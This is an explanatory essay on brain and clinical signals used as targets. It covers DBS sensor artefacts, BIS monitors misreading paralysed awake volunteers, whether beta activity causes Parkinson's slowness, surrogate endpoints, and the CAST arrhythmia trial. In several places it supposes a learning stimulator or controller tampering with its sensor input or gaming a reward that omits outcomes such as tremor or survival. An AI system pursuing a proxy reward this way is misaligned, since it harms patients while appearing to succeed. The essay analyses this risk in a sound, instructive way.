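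The second stage is to test the electronics without a brain. Sermon and colleagues found no half-frequency activity when one stimulator ran in salt water, and cite the same result for two Medtronic devices. But earlier work had traced a half-frequency signal in a stimulator made by the Chinese company PINS to noise in the device. Sampling can also create a false half-frequency signal. In simulations of 130 Hz pulses, a sampling rate of 3,185 Hz produced a strong false peak at 65 Hz, while a rate of 3,100 Hz did not. A train of 130 Hz pulses has components at every multiple of 130 Hz, including 3,120 Hz, which aliases to 65 Hz because it is 65 Hz below the 3,185 Hz sampling rate.

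Mathiopoulou, Habets and colleagues (2025), in *Gamma entrainment induced by deep brain stimulation as a biomarker*, found the half-frequency peak in 15 of 19 patients. In four of the five patients tested at 110, 125 and 145 Hz, the peak moved to half of each frequency. An entrained rhythm and a signal produced by the electronics could both follow the stimulator this closely, so that result does little to show which one the peak is. Other findings help more. Eight patients already had a rhythm at around 78 Hz without stimulation, and as the current rose, that rhythm drifted down until it locked to half the stimulation frequency. In three patients, the peak weakened or vanished at higher currents. In the nine patients who tapped their fingers during recording, the peak grew on average as they moved.

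These recordings came from the subthalamic nucleus, close to the stimulating contact, so distance from the electrode cannot rule out leakage. Seven of the 15 patients had no such rhythm before stimulation. *Pre-existing oscillatory activity as a condition for sub-harmonic entrainment* (Sermon, Starr and colleagues, 2024) models DBS as capturing a rhythm that already exists in the cortex, while another group's model has DBS creating one in the subthalamic nucleus. If the second model is right, a peak can be a real brain response even when no rhythm was there beforehand.

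Duchet, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering suppresses half-harmonic neural synchronisation to photic stimulation in humans*, studied half-frequency responses to flickering light, which involves no stimulating electrode. *Cortico-basal oscillations index naturalistic movements during deep brain stimulation* cites recent work that connects half-frequency responses during DBS with neurons firing in synchrony. This evidence suggests that the response comes from the brain in many patients, though each new device or sampling rate still needs to be checked.

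### Awake people who measured as anaesthetised

Anaesthesia provides the clearest human demonstration of a misleading brain reading. The bispectral index (BIS) is a number that a monitor computes from forehead electrodes to estimate how deeply a patient is anaesthetised. It runs from 100 for a fully awake person to 0 for no detectable brain activity, and anaesthetists generally aim for 40 to 60 (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2019, *Effects of neuromuscular blockade reversal on bispectral index and frontal electromyogram*).

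Forehead electrodes pick up muscle as well as brain. The electroencephalogram (EEG), the recording of brain activity from the scalp, covers roughly 0 to 50 Hz, while muscle activity covers about 30 to 300 Hz, so the two overlap. This matters because of how the monitor computes BIS. The manufacturer has not published the full algorithm, but *Advances in anesthesia technology are improving patient care, but many challenges remain* describes three components, and the most influential one in light anaesthesia is

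log (power at 30–47 Hz ÷ power at 11–20 Hz).

In an example with invented numbers, an awake person's brain contributes 2 units of power to the upper band and 5 to the lower, and the forehead muscles add 8 to the upper band. The component is then log₁₀(10/5), or about 0.3. If a drug paralyses the muscles, the component falls to log₁₀(2/5), or about −0.4. It has moved in the direction of sedation even though the brain's contribution has not changed.

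In 2003, Messner and two colleagues tested this on themselves. They took a muscle relaxant while awake, and their lowest BIS readings ranged from 9 to 64. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1* reports that they kept no raw EEG, so nobody could check what their brains had been doing. Peter Schuller and colleagues published a fuller study in 2015. Their entry in the Australian New Zealand Clinical Trials Registry gives the aim as finding out whether BIS behaved this way.

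Researchers recruited ten volunteers who worked in anaesthesia and gave them two muscle relaxants, suxamethonium and then rocuronium, without any anaesthetic. A tight cuff kept the drugs out of one forearm, so the volunteers could show they were awake by answering questions with hand signals while the rest of the body was paralysed. The researchers recorded BIS on two versions of the monitor, both in clinical use, along with a conventional 22-channel EEG.

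BIS dropped to around 80 almost at once, then fell sharply again several minutes later. The lowest values were 44 on one monitor and 47 on the other, well inside the range for general anaesthesia. Some volunteers stayed below 60 for several minutes. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* gives higher medians, 66 after suxamethonium and 73 after rocuronium, which would suggest sedation more than full anaesthesia. The raw EEG did not change, apart from losing the traces of muscle activity and eye movement. BIS returned to its starting level only after the volunteers could move again.

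Paralysis might also lower BIS by making the brain less alert, because stretch receptors in the muscles send signals that help keep the brain aroused. Kim and colleagues held the anaesthetic steady in 57 surgical patients and reversed their muscle relaxants with one of three drugs. Median BIS rose in all three groups, from 41 to 61 in one, but the researchers could not tell whether the cause was muscle activity in the recording or real arousal. In Schuller's volunteers, a loss of arousal is a poor explanation because the raw EEG did not change and the volunteers gave hand signals.

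Schuller's team later played the same EEG recordings into other monitors. Since the recordings were fixed, any fall in the number had to come from how the monitor processed them. In *Response of the GE Entropy™ monitor to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers* (Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery, 2023), the Entropy monitor's main index fell below 60 in eight of nine rocuronium trials and nine of ten suxamethonium trials. The monitor also gave slightly different numbers when it received the same recording again. *Response of the Conox quantitative electroencephalographic monitor to neuromuscular block* (Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery, 2025) reports that the Conox monitor's consciousness index fell below 60 in 15 of 19 trials, and that 42 per cent of its values during paralysis were below 60. Three brands of monitor are therefore vulnerable, although all three results rest on the same ten people.

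How often this harms patients is less clear. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* cites at least six clinical trials that allowed muscle relaxants and in which BIS monitoring reduced the number of patients who woke during surgery. Two of them compared BIS with an anaesthetic gas alarm instead of ordinary care, so they lacked a true control group. The post also cites studies in which a relaxant barely changed BIS in patients whose reading was already between 40 and 50. This is compatible with the volunteer results, because an anaesthetised patient has less muscle activity to lose. The error would then be largest in paralysed patients who are awake, the ones it is most important for the monitor to detect.

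### A reading is valid for a set of actions

The developers of BIS derived its formula from volunteers who received increasing doses of anaesthetic drugs. Anaesthetics reduce activity in the forehead muscles as well as the brain, so muscle activity in the recording did little harm and may even have helped to separate awake people from unconscious ones. A muscle relaxant, however, can stop muscle activity in someone who is still awake. BIS can therefore be reliable while anaesthetic is the only drug in use but become unreliable once a relaxant is available too. This can happen even if the algorithm was not designed to use muscle activity. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* describes a reconstruction of the algorithm that found no deliberate muscle component but confirmed that muscle and brain signals overlap in frequency.

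An anaesthetist who gives a muscle relaxant so that a surgeon can operate is not tampering with the input, because nobody chose the drug for its effect on the BIS reading. But a learning controller rewarded on BIS could come to favour the drug for that effect if it were able to give it. Schuller and colleagues caution that studies done without muscle relaxants can mislead doctors whose patients are paralysed.

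When an implant's current is steady, the contacts beside the electrode can give a usable beta reading. But if the controller can ramp the current from zero to full in a third of a second, each ramp adds a false burst to the reading. Evidence collected at a steady current therefore doesn't validate the sensor for a controller that can make such fast ramps.

### Checking the sensor

The simplest check is to switch the stimulation off. An artefact of the current should disappear within a second or so, while a change in brain activity may take longer to fade. Feldmann and colleagues found that beta power returned to its original level after stimulation stopped, within 13 seconds in 60 per cent of patients. The stimulation circuit has to be off as well as the current, or the heartbeat can still contaminate the recording. However, a reading that is accurate with stimulation off may still be inaccurate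 with it on.

A second sensor helps if it is unlikely to share the same fault. In the recordings of Ansó and colleagues, the ramps disturbed the signal at the deep contacts but left no such trace at electrodes on the surface of the brain. A sensor on the wrist would be free of the implant's electrical artefacts, but it measures movement rather than beta activity. Two sensors can also disagree because they measure different things, so a disagreement is a reason to investigate but does not show which sensor, if either, is faulty.

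Engineers should also look at the unfiltered recording. Ansó and colleagues' transients were easy to confuse with real bursts after filtering, but stood out as large, slow waves before it. Comparing neighbouring frequencies is another check. In Feldmann and colleagues' study, stimulation lowered beta power without significantly changing power at 5 to 8 Hz, which makes a general loss of signal unlikely.

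The most demanding check is a known perturbation, which means changing either the brain or the recording conditions while holding the other fixed. A dose of levodopa changes the brain but not the amplifier. Recording from a tank of salt water removes the brain but keeps the electronics, and giving an awake volunteer a muscle relaxant removes muscle activity but leaves consciousness intact. For a controller that chooses its own actions, the perturbations need to include every kind of action it can take, alone and in combination. This check depends on someone thinking of the right perturbation. BIS had been in use since 1994, but Messner and his colleagues didn't publish their muscle relaxant test until 2003.

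## Whether beta activity causes Parkinson's slowness

The invented example with D, U and E assumed that some beta activity drives a patient's symptoms. If none does, all real beta activity belongs in U. Even with a perfect sensor, a stimulator rewarded for lowering beta activity could then receive its full reward and leave the patient as slow as before.

Parkinson's disease kills brain cells that produce dopamine, a chemical messenger that the movement circuits need. The loss of dopamine might slow movement by raising beta activity:

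- dopamine loss → beta activity → slowness

Or it might cause the two separately:

- dopamine loss → beta activity
- dopamine loss → slowness

Dopamine loss could raise beta activity, which then causes slowness (a chain), or it could cause both separately (a fork). If all three start at 10, a drug that halves the effect of the dopamine loss lowers beta activity and slowness to 5 in both arrangements, so the drug's effect can't show which one is correct. Lowering beta activity directly to 5 while dopamine loss stays at 10 would show this, because slowness would fall to 5 in the chain but stay at 10 in the fork.

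In a chain, any method of lowering beta activity should help, provided it does no other harm. In a fork, a method helps only if it also acts on something else. A real brain could combine the two, with beta activity causing part of the slowness. Moving less could also raise a person's average beta reading, because beta activity drops before each movement.

Levodopa and DBS both lower beta activity as movement improves. *Opportunities and challenges for deep brain stimulation electrode-guided neurofeedback for symptom mitigation* (Bichsel, Imbach and Gassert, 2025) cites falls of 54 to 59 per cent with levodopa and about 46 per cent with DBS alone. But levodopa replaces missing dopamine, and DBS changes more in the circuit than its rhythm, so each treatment could lower beta activity and improve movement separately. To test whether beta activity causes slowness, researchers have to change beta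 activity itself.

### Raising beta activity in patients

DBS for Parkinson's disease usually runs at around 130 Hz. Researchers can also use a patient's implant to deliver much slower pulses, which can raise beta activity. Werner, Schnitzler and Hirschmann (2025), in *Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation in the Beta Frequency Range*, did this with 14 patients who were on their usual medication. They stimulated only the left side of the brain, which controls the right hand, at frequencies between 10 and 30 Hz. The current alternated between five seconds on and three seconds off while the patients tapped with their right index finger as fast as they could. A magnetoencephalography scanner, which detects the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, recorded cortical activity.

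With the current on, patients made on average 6.67 fewer taps a minute than in the pauses, a difference of 0.57 standard deviations. The effect did not differ significantly between stimulation frequencies.

The stimulation also shifted beta power in the cortex towards the stimulated side. Werner and colleagues measured the balance between the two sides as

(left − right) ÷ (left + right)

where "left" and "right" are the power over each hemisphere. Patients with a larger shift slowed down more. The correlation was −0.63, so the shift accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in slowing.

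To avoid artefacts from the pulses, the researchers examined the signal just after each train ended. The extra power lasted about 400 milliseconds and peaked near 15 Hz whichever frequency they used, whereas an artefact would have matched the frequency of the pulses. The correlation with tapping is less secure because it depends on recordings made while the current was on. The team limited that analysis to 14 to 18 Hz and left out the 16 Hz condition. They argue that an artefact would be more likely to distort the correlation than to create it.

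This result would be expected if the current raised beta activity and the beta activity then slowed movement, but the current may instead have slowed movement in some other way and raised cortical beta activity as a by-product. Werner and colleagues acknowledge this, and they had no recordings from the deep structures they stimulated. They also did not test a frequency well above the beta range, though earlier studies they cite found that stimulation slowed movement at beta frequencies but not above 100 Hz.

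They also cite a drug study that supports the same conclusion without electrical stimulation. Zolpidem, a sleeping pill, reduced the imbalance in beta power between patients' hemispheres, and the patients whose imbalance shrank more also improved more. Two methods this different are less likely to share a side effect, although a drug that acts across the brain has many of its own.

### Raising beta activity in healthy rats

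If beta activity were enough to cause slowness, adding it to a healthy animal's brain should slow the animal. Swan, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Beta Frequency Oscillations in the Subthalamic Nucleus Are Not Sufficient*, tested this in rats. They stimulated the subthalamic nucleus with 15, 20 or 25 bursts of pulses a second to imitate the way single neurons fire in patients.

They found one further pattern using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines the best candidates so far to make new ones. It searched for the sequence of pulses that produced the most beta activity in a computer model of the circuit. This was in effect the opposite of rewarding a stimulator for lowering beta activity. In live rats, the burst patterns also raised beta activity in a structure downstream of the subthalamic nucleus and in the motor cortex, generally by more than evenly spaced pulses at the same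 rates.

The rats did not become detectably slower on any of five movement tests. These included timing how long a rat took to let go of a bar and counting the steps its front paws made when a researcher dragged it backwards. Some burst patterns made rats attempt a lever-pressing task less often. But steady stimulation at 225 Hz, which did not raise beta activity, had the same effect, and the rats' success rate did not change.

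The strength of this null result depends on how sensitive the tests were, which the researchers checked by giving rats a toxin that destroys dopamine cells. Three of the five tests detected the damage. The other two missed it, partly because the rats were not interested in exploring the test chamber, so they are little use for judging the stimulation either. With five rats, there was an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect a third as large as the toxin's on the bar test, or half as large on the stepping test, so smaller effects could easily have gone unnoticed.

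The patient and rat results are compatible because Werner and colleagues found a slight slowing in people whose brains already lacked dopamine, while Swan and colleagues were looking for a substantial deficit in healthy animals. Extra beta activity might slow movement only if the disease has already damaged the circuit. Swan and colleagues tested this in rats given both the toxin and levodopa, and again found no slowing. But they had only three such rats, and levodopa reduced how much beta activity stimulation could add.

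Their summary suggests that beta activity is not causally related to slowness. The experiment does not show this, because beta activity could contribute to slowness without being enough to cause it on its own. They are more cautious in their discussion, where they accept that artificial beta activity may differ from the kind that develops with the disease, and that nobody knows how much of it should produce a visible deficit.

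In an earlier experiment, rats given a dopamine-blocking drug became less mobile immediately, but beta activity in their sensorimotor cortex did not rise until the fourth day. Something other than extra cortical beta activity must have slowed them before then.

### Patients who lower their own beta activity

A treatment has to lower beta activity, and evidence that raising it slows people does not establish that lowering it helps. In neurofeedback, a person watches a display of their own brain activity and learns to change that activity. No current or drug enters the brain, so neither can explain any benefit. Much like a learning agent, the patient tries one mental strategy after another and keeps whichever changes the display.

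*Subthalamic beta-targeted neurofeedback speeds up movement initiation but increases tremor* (He, Mostofi and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on 21 brain hemispheres in 12 patients who had recently received DBS electrodes and had taken no dopamine medication overnight. Each patient watched a picture of a basketball, which dropped whenever average beta power over the previous half-second exceeded a threshold. The ball disappeared after four to eight seconds. Two or three seconds later, at a signal, the patient pinched a force meter as quickly as possible. Patients tried to keep the ball up in the training trials and watched it without trying to influence it in the control trials.

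Training reduced the share of time spent in strong beta bursts from 22.4 to 17.4 per cent. Average reaction time fell by just under 5 per cent, from 511 to 487 milliseconds. Patients could have kept the ball up by moving a hand, which lowers beta activity, so the researchers recorded muscle activity in both forearms. They found no difference between the conditions.

Patients could also have kept the ball up by imagining a movement, a strategy the researchers had suggested. This might lower beta activity and separately prepare the hand to move, which would be a fork. The study had no sham condition, in which the ball would have moved independently of the patient's brain activity. The researchers had found in an earlier study of healthy people that real feedback worked better than sham feedback, and they worried that sham trials would interfere with learning in the short time available. They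 acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of mental strategy.

The researchers compared subsets of training and control trials with similar beta power, and the difference in reaction time disappeared. This fits a chain, in which training lowers beta activity and lower beta activity speeds reactions. But it does not rule out a fork, in which imagining a movement both lowers beta activity and prepares the hand. Matching trials on beta power may simply match them on how successfully people imagined the movement. In a separate statistical model, training still affected reaction time after the researchers accounted for beta activity.

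As a control, Bichsel, Stieglitz and colleagues (2021), in *Deep brain electrical neurofeedback allows Parkinson patients to control pathological oscillations*, had patients change beta activity in both directions, moving a disc left by lowering it and right by raising it. Concentration and eye movements were similar in both tasks, so they cannot easily explain a difference in beta activity between them. The team enrolled ten patients but excluded two whose recordings contained large artefacts. By the final round of training, the median reduction in beta activity was 15 per cent.

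After each one-minute block in that round, patients rotated their more affected hand back and forth as fast as they could. The seven patients with usable movement data made a median of 9 per cent more rotations after lowering beta activity than after resting, and the rotations were not significantly smaller. Because this comparison was with rest, the two-way control supports the claim that patients controlled their beta activity, but not the claim that they moved faster because of it. By the end, several patients were lowering beta activity by imagining running, walking or cycling, which might itself prepare them to move.

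Two days later, patients again moved their hands faster when they used the same mental strategies, this time in all eight cases. By then, surgeons had connected the electrodes to the implanted stimulator, so the team could no longer provide feedback. The result suggests that people can keep using what they learned, but it does not show that lower beta activity produced the second improvement.

A 2024 study by Rohr-Fukuma and colleagues moved the method to fully implanted devices. According to the 2025 review by Bichsel and colleagues, who took part in that work, eight patients receiving both DBS and medication lowered the signal by a median of 31 per cent in the last round, after only four minutes of practice. The figure measures control of the signal, so it is not evidence that the patients moved better.

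In *Neurofeedback as an emerging rehabilitation strategy for Parkinson's disease*, Diotaiuti, Di Siena and colleagues (2026) also find, across the field, that patients can often change the signal they are watching but that the clinical benefit is uncertain. In one 2025 study they describe, patients who lowered beta activity through their implants improved on some measures of leg movement but not across all types of movement. Their table of studies omits the 2020 and 2021 experiments, so their view of neurofeedback through implanted electrodes rests on three later ones.

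Beta activity is probably one of several causes of slowness in people who already have Parkinson's disease. Stimulation that raised beta activity made patients a little slower, and patients who lowered it became a little faster. Each experiment could be explained another way, but a single alternative would have to account for the results with electrical pulses, a sleeping pill and mental effort. The effects were small, so a designer can't assume that a large fall in beta activity will bring an equally large improvement in movement.

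### Better for slowness, worse for tremor

Five of the patients in the basketball experiment had a tremor at rest, so He and colleagues also studied tremor during the training. They measured it with a motion sensor on the hand opposite each of nine hemispheres. For seven of the nine, tremor was stronger during training than during passive watching. Trial by trial, lower beta activity also predicted more tremor.

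Mental effort might have made the tremor worse, since keeping the ball up is harder than watching it, but He and colleagues doubt that effort is the whole explanation. Two of the patients with tremor trained on a second day, and their tremor increased more than it had on the first. The patients who returned that day had, as a group, become better at controlling the signal. Two patients are too few to settle this, but other studies have also found that while a tremor is present, beta activity falls and activity at the tremor's own frequency, about 3 to 7 Hz, rises. Bichsel and colleagues found faster hand movements in 2021 but did not measure tremor, so it is unknown whether their patients' tremor got worse.

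The invented example can include a second symptom. Keep the slowness score at 10 + 3D, and add

tremor score = 5 + 2 × (6 − D)

At the start, D is 6, slowness is 28 and tremor is 5. Lowering D to 2 reduces slowness to 16 but raises tremor to 13. If the patient minds both equally, the total falls from 33 to 29, so the change helps. For a patient who minds tremor twice as much as slowness, the weighted total rises from 38 to 42, so the change leaves that patient worse off. The stimulator's reward rises by 4 in both cases.

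If a patient minds tremor more than slowness, this would be gaming rather than tampering, because the sensor would be accurate and the problem would be that the reward function left out tremor.

A stimulator with fixed rules can have the same problem. He and colleagues cite earlier work in which tremor returned in about one in five patients when DBS switched on only during high beta activity. If beta activity falls during a tremor, the device may stop stimulating when the patient needs it.

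Some patients have no clear beta peak. The electrode may lie too far from the tissue where the rhythm is strongest, or the patient may be slow without much excess beta activity, as the rats on the dopamine-blocking drug were at first. Both neurofeedback teams tuned the display to a frequency chosen for each patient, so it is hard to apply their results to someone without such a rhythm. In the 2021 experiment, patients with milder symptoms were also less able to lower their beta activity, and Bichsel and colleagues suggest that they may have had less excess to remove. In a patient without a peak, a learning stimulator could still earn reward by reducing the remaining background activity in the band, but these experiments give no reason to expect the patient to move faster as a result.

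## When a signal can stand in for a patient's health

Even if beta activity causes some of the slowness in Parkinson's disease, a trial that measured only beta activity could lead to the wrong conclusion about a treatment, because the treatment might also affect patients in ways that bypass the signal. Statisticians have studied this problem mostly in drug trials, where they ask whether a surrogate endpoint can replace a clinical outcome. Surrogates are tempting because deaths and heart attacks may take years to occur, so a trial that waits for them has to be large, long or both.

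### Prentice's criterion

*Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) defines a surrogate as a measurement for which a test for a difference between treatments is also a valid test for a difference in the true outcome. A surrogate has to be related to the outcome, but Prentice argued that this is not enough.

Prentice turned this into conditions that researchers can check against data, using the time until an event such as death as the outcome. *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases* (Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin, 1992) gives a simpler version for an outcome that either happens or doesn't. X is the treatment group, S is the surrogate, and T = 1 means the patient has the bad outcome. The vertical bar means "given".

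P(T = 1 | S, X) = P(T = 1 | S)

P(T = 1 | S) ≠ P(T = 1)

The equation requires patients with the same surrogate value to have the same risk, whichever treatment they received. The inequality requires the surrogate to carry some information about the outcome.

To see why the equation matters, split a group's overall risk by surrogate value:

P(T = 1 | X) = sum over all values s of P(T = 1 | S = s, X) × P(S = s | X)

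If the equation holds, X drops out of the first factor. Treatment can then change the overall risk only by changing how many patients have each surrogate value, so a treatment that does not change the surrogate does not change the risk either. To infer a changed risk from a changed surrogate, we must also assume that the treatment does not move some patients to safer values and others to riskier ones in such a way that the effects cancel exactly.

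For a stimulator, the equation would mean that stimulated and unstimulated patients with the same beta power are equally ill on average. If the outcome includes balance and the current disturbs balance directly, the equation does not hold, even if the sensor measures beta power perfectly.

### How much of the effect the surrogate explains

Prentice's condition is all or nothing, so Freedman and colleagues proposed a measure of how close a surrogate comes to meeting it. Let τ be the treatment's effect on the outcome, and let τₐ be the effect that remains when researchers compare patients with the same surrogate value. The proportion explained is

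1 − τₐ/τ

A surrogate that captures the whole effect leaves τₐ at 0, which gives a proportion of 1.

They applied this to a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 men with high cholesterol. Over an average of 7.4 years, 6.9 per cent of the men on the drug had a heart attack or died of coronary disease, against 8.8 per cent on placebo. The treatment effect, measured as a difference in log odds, was −0.261. Adjusting for cholesterol at one year shrank it to −0.131, so cholesterol explained 1 − 0.131/0.261, or about half, of the benefit.

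The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.07 to 5.91. The remaining effect of −0.131 was not statistically significant, so the data were consistent with Prentice's condition, but also with cholesterol explaining very little. The data could not settle the question because the drug's total effect was only about twice its standard error. Freedman and colleagues calculated that at this level of precision, a surrogate that explained the whole effect would have only about a 39 per cent chance of being shown to explain at least half of it. If the effect were four times its standard error, the chance would be 92 per cent.

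*Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that Prentice's approach ignores common causes of the surrogate and the outcome, a problem that a larger trial would not fix. Suppose stimulation lowers beta activity and does no harm. An unstimulated patient with a low reading probably has mild disease, while a stimulated patient with the same reading may have severe disease and a reading lowered by the stimulation. If severe disease also causes falls through something other than beta activity, the stimulated patient will fall more often, and comparing patients with the same reading will make harmless stimulation look dangerous. Under other causal relationships, the same error could hide a real harm. Randomisation doesn't prevent this, because it balances the groups as a whole and not the subsets who later have the same reading.

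Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) add that the conditions are equivalent to Prentice's own definition only for yes-or-no endpoints. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for writing up trials, describes the criteria as important in concept but of limited use in practice.

Many researchers now evaluate surrogates by pooling several trials. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain that this lets researchers separate whether patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes from whether treatment helped patients more in the trials where it moved the surrogate further. The modest link between beta activity and motor severity across patients is evidence only on the first question. Each trial provides just one data point on the second, so showing that a surrogate can replace the clinical outcome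 requires many trials that measured both.

### The surrogate paradox

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment makes patients worse even though it improves a signal that correlates with better health. This can happen even when the signal is a proven cause of better health. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines the paradox for a surrogate that has a beneficial average effect on the outcome, and notes that knowing the direction of this effect cannot rule the paradox out.

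A second path from treatment to outcome is enough to produce it. Return to the invented stimulator, and set the unrelated activity U and the artefact E to zero, so that the reading is exactly D, the activity that drives the symptoms. Each unit of current, c, lowers D by 1 from its starting value of 6. The current also does some harm of its own, which grows with the square of c:

symptom score = 10 + 3D + c²

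| Current (c) | Reading (D) | Reward (−D) | Harm from the current (c²) | Symptom score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | −6 | 0 | 28 |
| 1 | 5 | −5 | 1 | 26 |
| 2 | 4 | −4 | 4 | 26 |
| 3 | 3 | −3 | 9 | 28 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 | 16 | 32 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 46 |

At any fixed current, a patient with a lower reading has fewer symptoms. But in a trial comparing 4 units of current with none, the current would lower the reading from 6 to 2 and raise the symptom score from 28 to 32.

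A trial of 1 unit of current would show a benefit of 2 points. Among patients with the same reading, that current adds 1 point of harm, so the proportion explained is 1 − (1 ÷ −2), or 1.5. The surrogate appears to explain 150 per cent of the benefit because the lower reading accounts for 3 points of benefit and the second path for 1 point of harm. A proportion above 1 can therefore indicate hidden harm, if the trial is precise enough to distinguish it from noise.

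The paradox can also arise without a second path if the treatment lowers the signal mostly in patients whose symptoms don't depend on it and raises it in patients whose symptoms do. Suppose that in 80 of 100 patients, treatment lowers the reading by 4, but the reading doesn't affect their symptoms. In the other 20, treatment raises the reading by 2, and each unit adds 3 points to the symptom score. Across all 100 patients, the average reading falls by 2.8, but the average symptom score rises by 1.2.

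Such patients are hard to identify because a trial normally observes each person under only one treatment. In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore consider a range of possible relationships between how each patient would do with and without the treatment. They then evaluate how well the surrogate would predict individual benefit in the worst case. If the data don't rule out that the signal and the outcome move in opposite directions, their method gives the surrogate little or no weight.

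*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox, for a surrogate and an outcome where higher is better:

- Within each group, patients with higher surrogate values tend to have better outcomes.
- Treatment shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards, or leaves it where it was.
- At every surrogate value, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones.

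In the table, the last condition fails at every current above zero, but treatment makes patients worse only at currents above 3. So the conditions are sufficient but stricter than necessary. Checking the last one also requires the clinical outcomes that the surrogate was meant to replace.

### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a well-documented medical case of the paradox. Heart attack survivors who have frequent premature beats that start in the heart's lower chambers are at higher risk of sudden death. Several drugs suppress these extra beats. The trial's registry entry, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, states that beta-blockers were the only such drugs known to reduce deaths, and they have many other effects. Most trials of the other drugs had been small. A pilot study of 500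 patients showed that doctors could adjust doses by monitoring the heartbeat, but it was too small to measure any effect on mortality.

The main trial began in 1987 and recruited people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six premature heartbeats an hour, with few or no symptoms from them. Doctors first gave each patient encainide, flecainide or moricizine openly, and used a portable heart monitor to check whether the drug suppressed the premature beats. According to *Preliminary report* (1989), the trial's first publication, 2,309 patients had entered this stage by the end of March 1989, and a drug had suppressed the arrhythmia in 1,727 of them (75 per cent). The investigators randomly assigned only these patients to active drug or placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew who had received which.

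Every patient in the randomised comparison had already had their premature beats suppressed by one of the drugs, so the design left little doubt that the drugs could change the signal.

| Encainide and flecainide after an average of 10 months | Active drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the preliminary report | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
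| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Patients in the final analysis | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from any cause | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The final death counts come from Journal Watch (1991). In the preliminary figures, there was about one extra death for every 21 patients who took an active drug. The investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide in April 1989 but kept comparing moricizine with placebo until August 1991, when they stopped that comparison early too. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (American College of Cardiology, 2010) reports that moricizine was associated with excess deaths in the first 14 days of treatment. In the longer phase, there were 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

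Arrhythmia killed 43 patients on encainide or flecainide and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems killed 17 on the drugs and 5 on placebo. The investigators could not identify how the drugs caused the extra deaths. Premature beats may contribute to sudden death, in which case suppressing them helped, but the drugs did more harm in some other way. Or the beats may only be a sign of a damaged heart, so suppressing them did no good and the drugs only did harm. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations because both predict more deaths on the drugs.

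The sensors in CAST worked. If a learning system had chosen the drugs to earn a reward for fewer premature beats, this would have been gaming, because the reward would have tracked the beats accurately without measuring survival. The doctors had no such reward, but they chose each patient's treatment by its effect on the signal.

### Brain signals as targets

Controlled studies have also tested three treatments that aim to change brain rhythms. None produced anything like the deaths in CAST, but in all three the signal was a poor guide to whether patients benefited.

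Some children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) have a high theta/beta ratio, meaning that slow theta waves (roughly 4 to 8 Hz) are strong relative to beta waves in their scalp recordings. In neurofeedback for ADHD, a child plays a game that rewards a lower ratio. The Neurofeedback Collaborative Group (2021) tested this in 144 children aged 7 to 10 who had both ADHD and a high ratio. The control group played the same game, but it responded to prerecorded brain activity. The researchers added each child's own artefacts, such as signals from blinks, to the recording so that the display seemed real.

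Parents and teachers rated inattention without knowing which children had received real feedback. Both groups improved by about 1.5 standard deviations. The groups differed by 0.01 standard deviations at the end of treatment and 0.23 after 13 months, and neither difference was statistically significant. Without the control group, the treatment would have looked very effective. Training the ratio brought no detectable benefit beyond the rest of the programme, though the ratings do not establish whether the real feedback lowered the children's ratios.

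In work on sleep, stimulation clearly did change the signal. Deep sleep contains large slow waves, around one a second, which many researchers think help the brain to store memories. A device can detect a slow wave and play a brief sound timed to strengthen the waves that follow. Earlier work had reported that this improved memory for pairs of words. Henin and colleagues (2019) tested it on 12 people during a daytime nap, measuring memory with a navigation task in virtual reality. They then repeated the word-pair experiment overnight with 19 people, this time double-blind. In both experiments, the sounds strengthened slow waves and spindles, which are short bursts of faster activity also linked to memory, but memory was no better than with sham stimulation.

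The third treatment uses light, sometimes with sound, that pulses 40 times a second. Gamma activity, the brain's fast rhythms around this frequency, is disturbed in Alzheimer's disease. In 2016, Iaccarino and colleagues reported that 40 Hz flicker reduced amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the disease, in the visual cortex of mice. Soula and colleagues (2023) tried to replicate the effect in two mouse models and found no reliable change in amyloid plaques. They also recorded from electrodes in the visual cortex, entorhinal cortex and hippocampus. The flicker did not engage the brain's own gamma rhythms, and neurons in the hippocampus responded only weakly.

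Whether the signal changed therefore depends on how we define it. Neurons that respond to each flash can add power at 40 Hz, so a treatment might succeed if its target is 40 Hz power but fail if its target is the brain's native rhythm.

The results in people are also mixed. Cognito Therapeutics (2026), which is developing a 40 Hz light and sound headset called Spectris, reported EEG results from its early OVERTURE study. In Alzheimer's disease, EEG power tends to shift towards lower frequencies. Over 24 weeks, this shift was smaller in treated patients than in the sham group. Within the treated group, patients with a smaller shift also kept more of their daily function and lost less brain volume. That is a correlation across individual patients, and it could arise simply because people whose disease progresses slowly do better on every measure.

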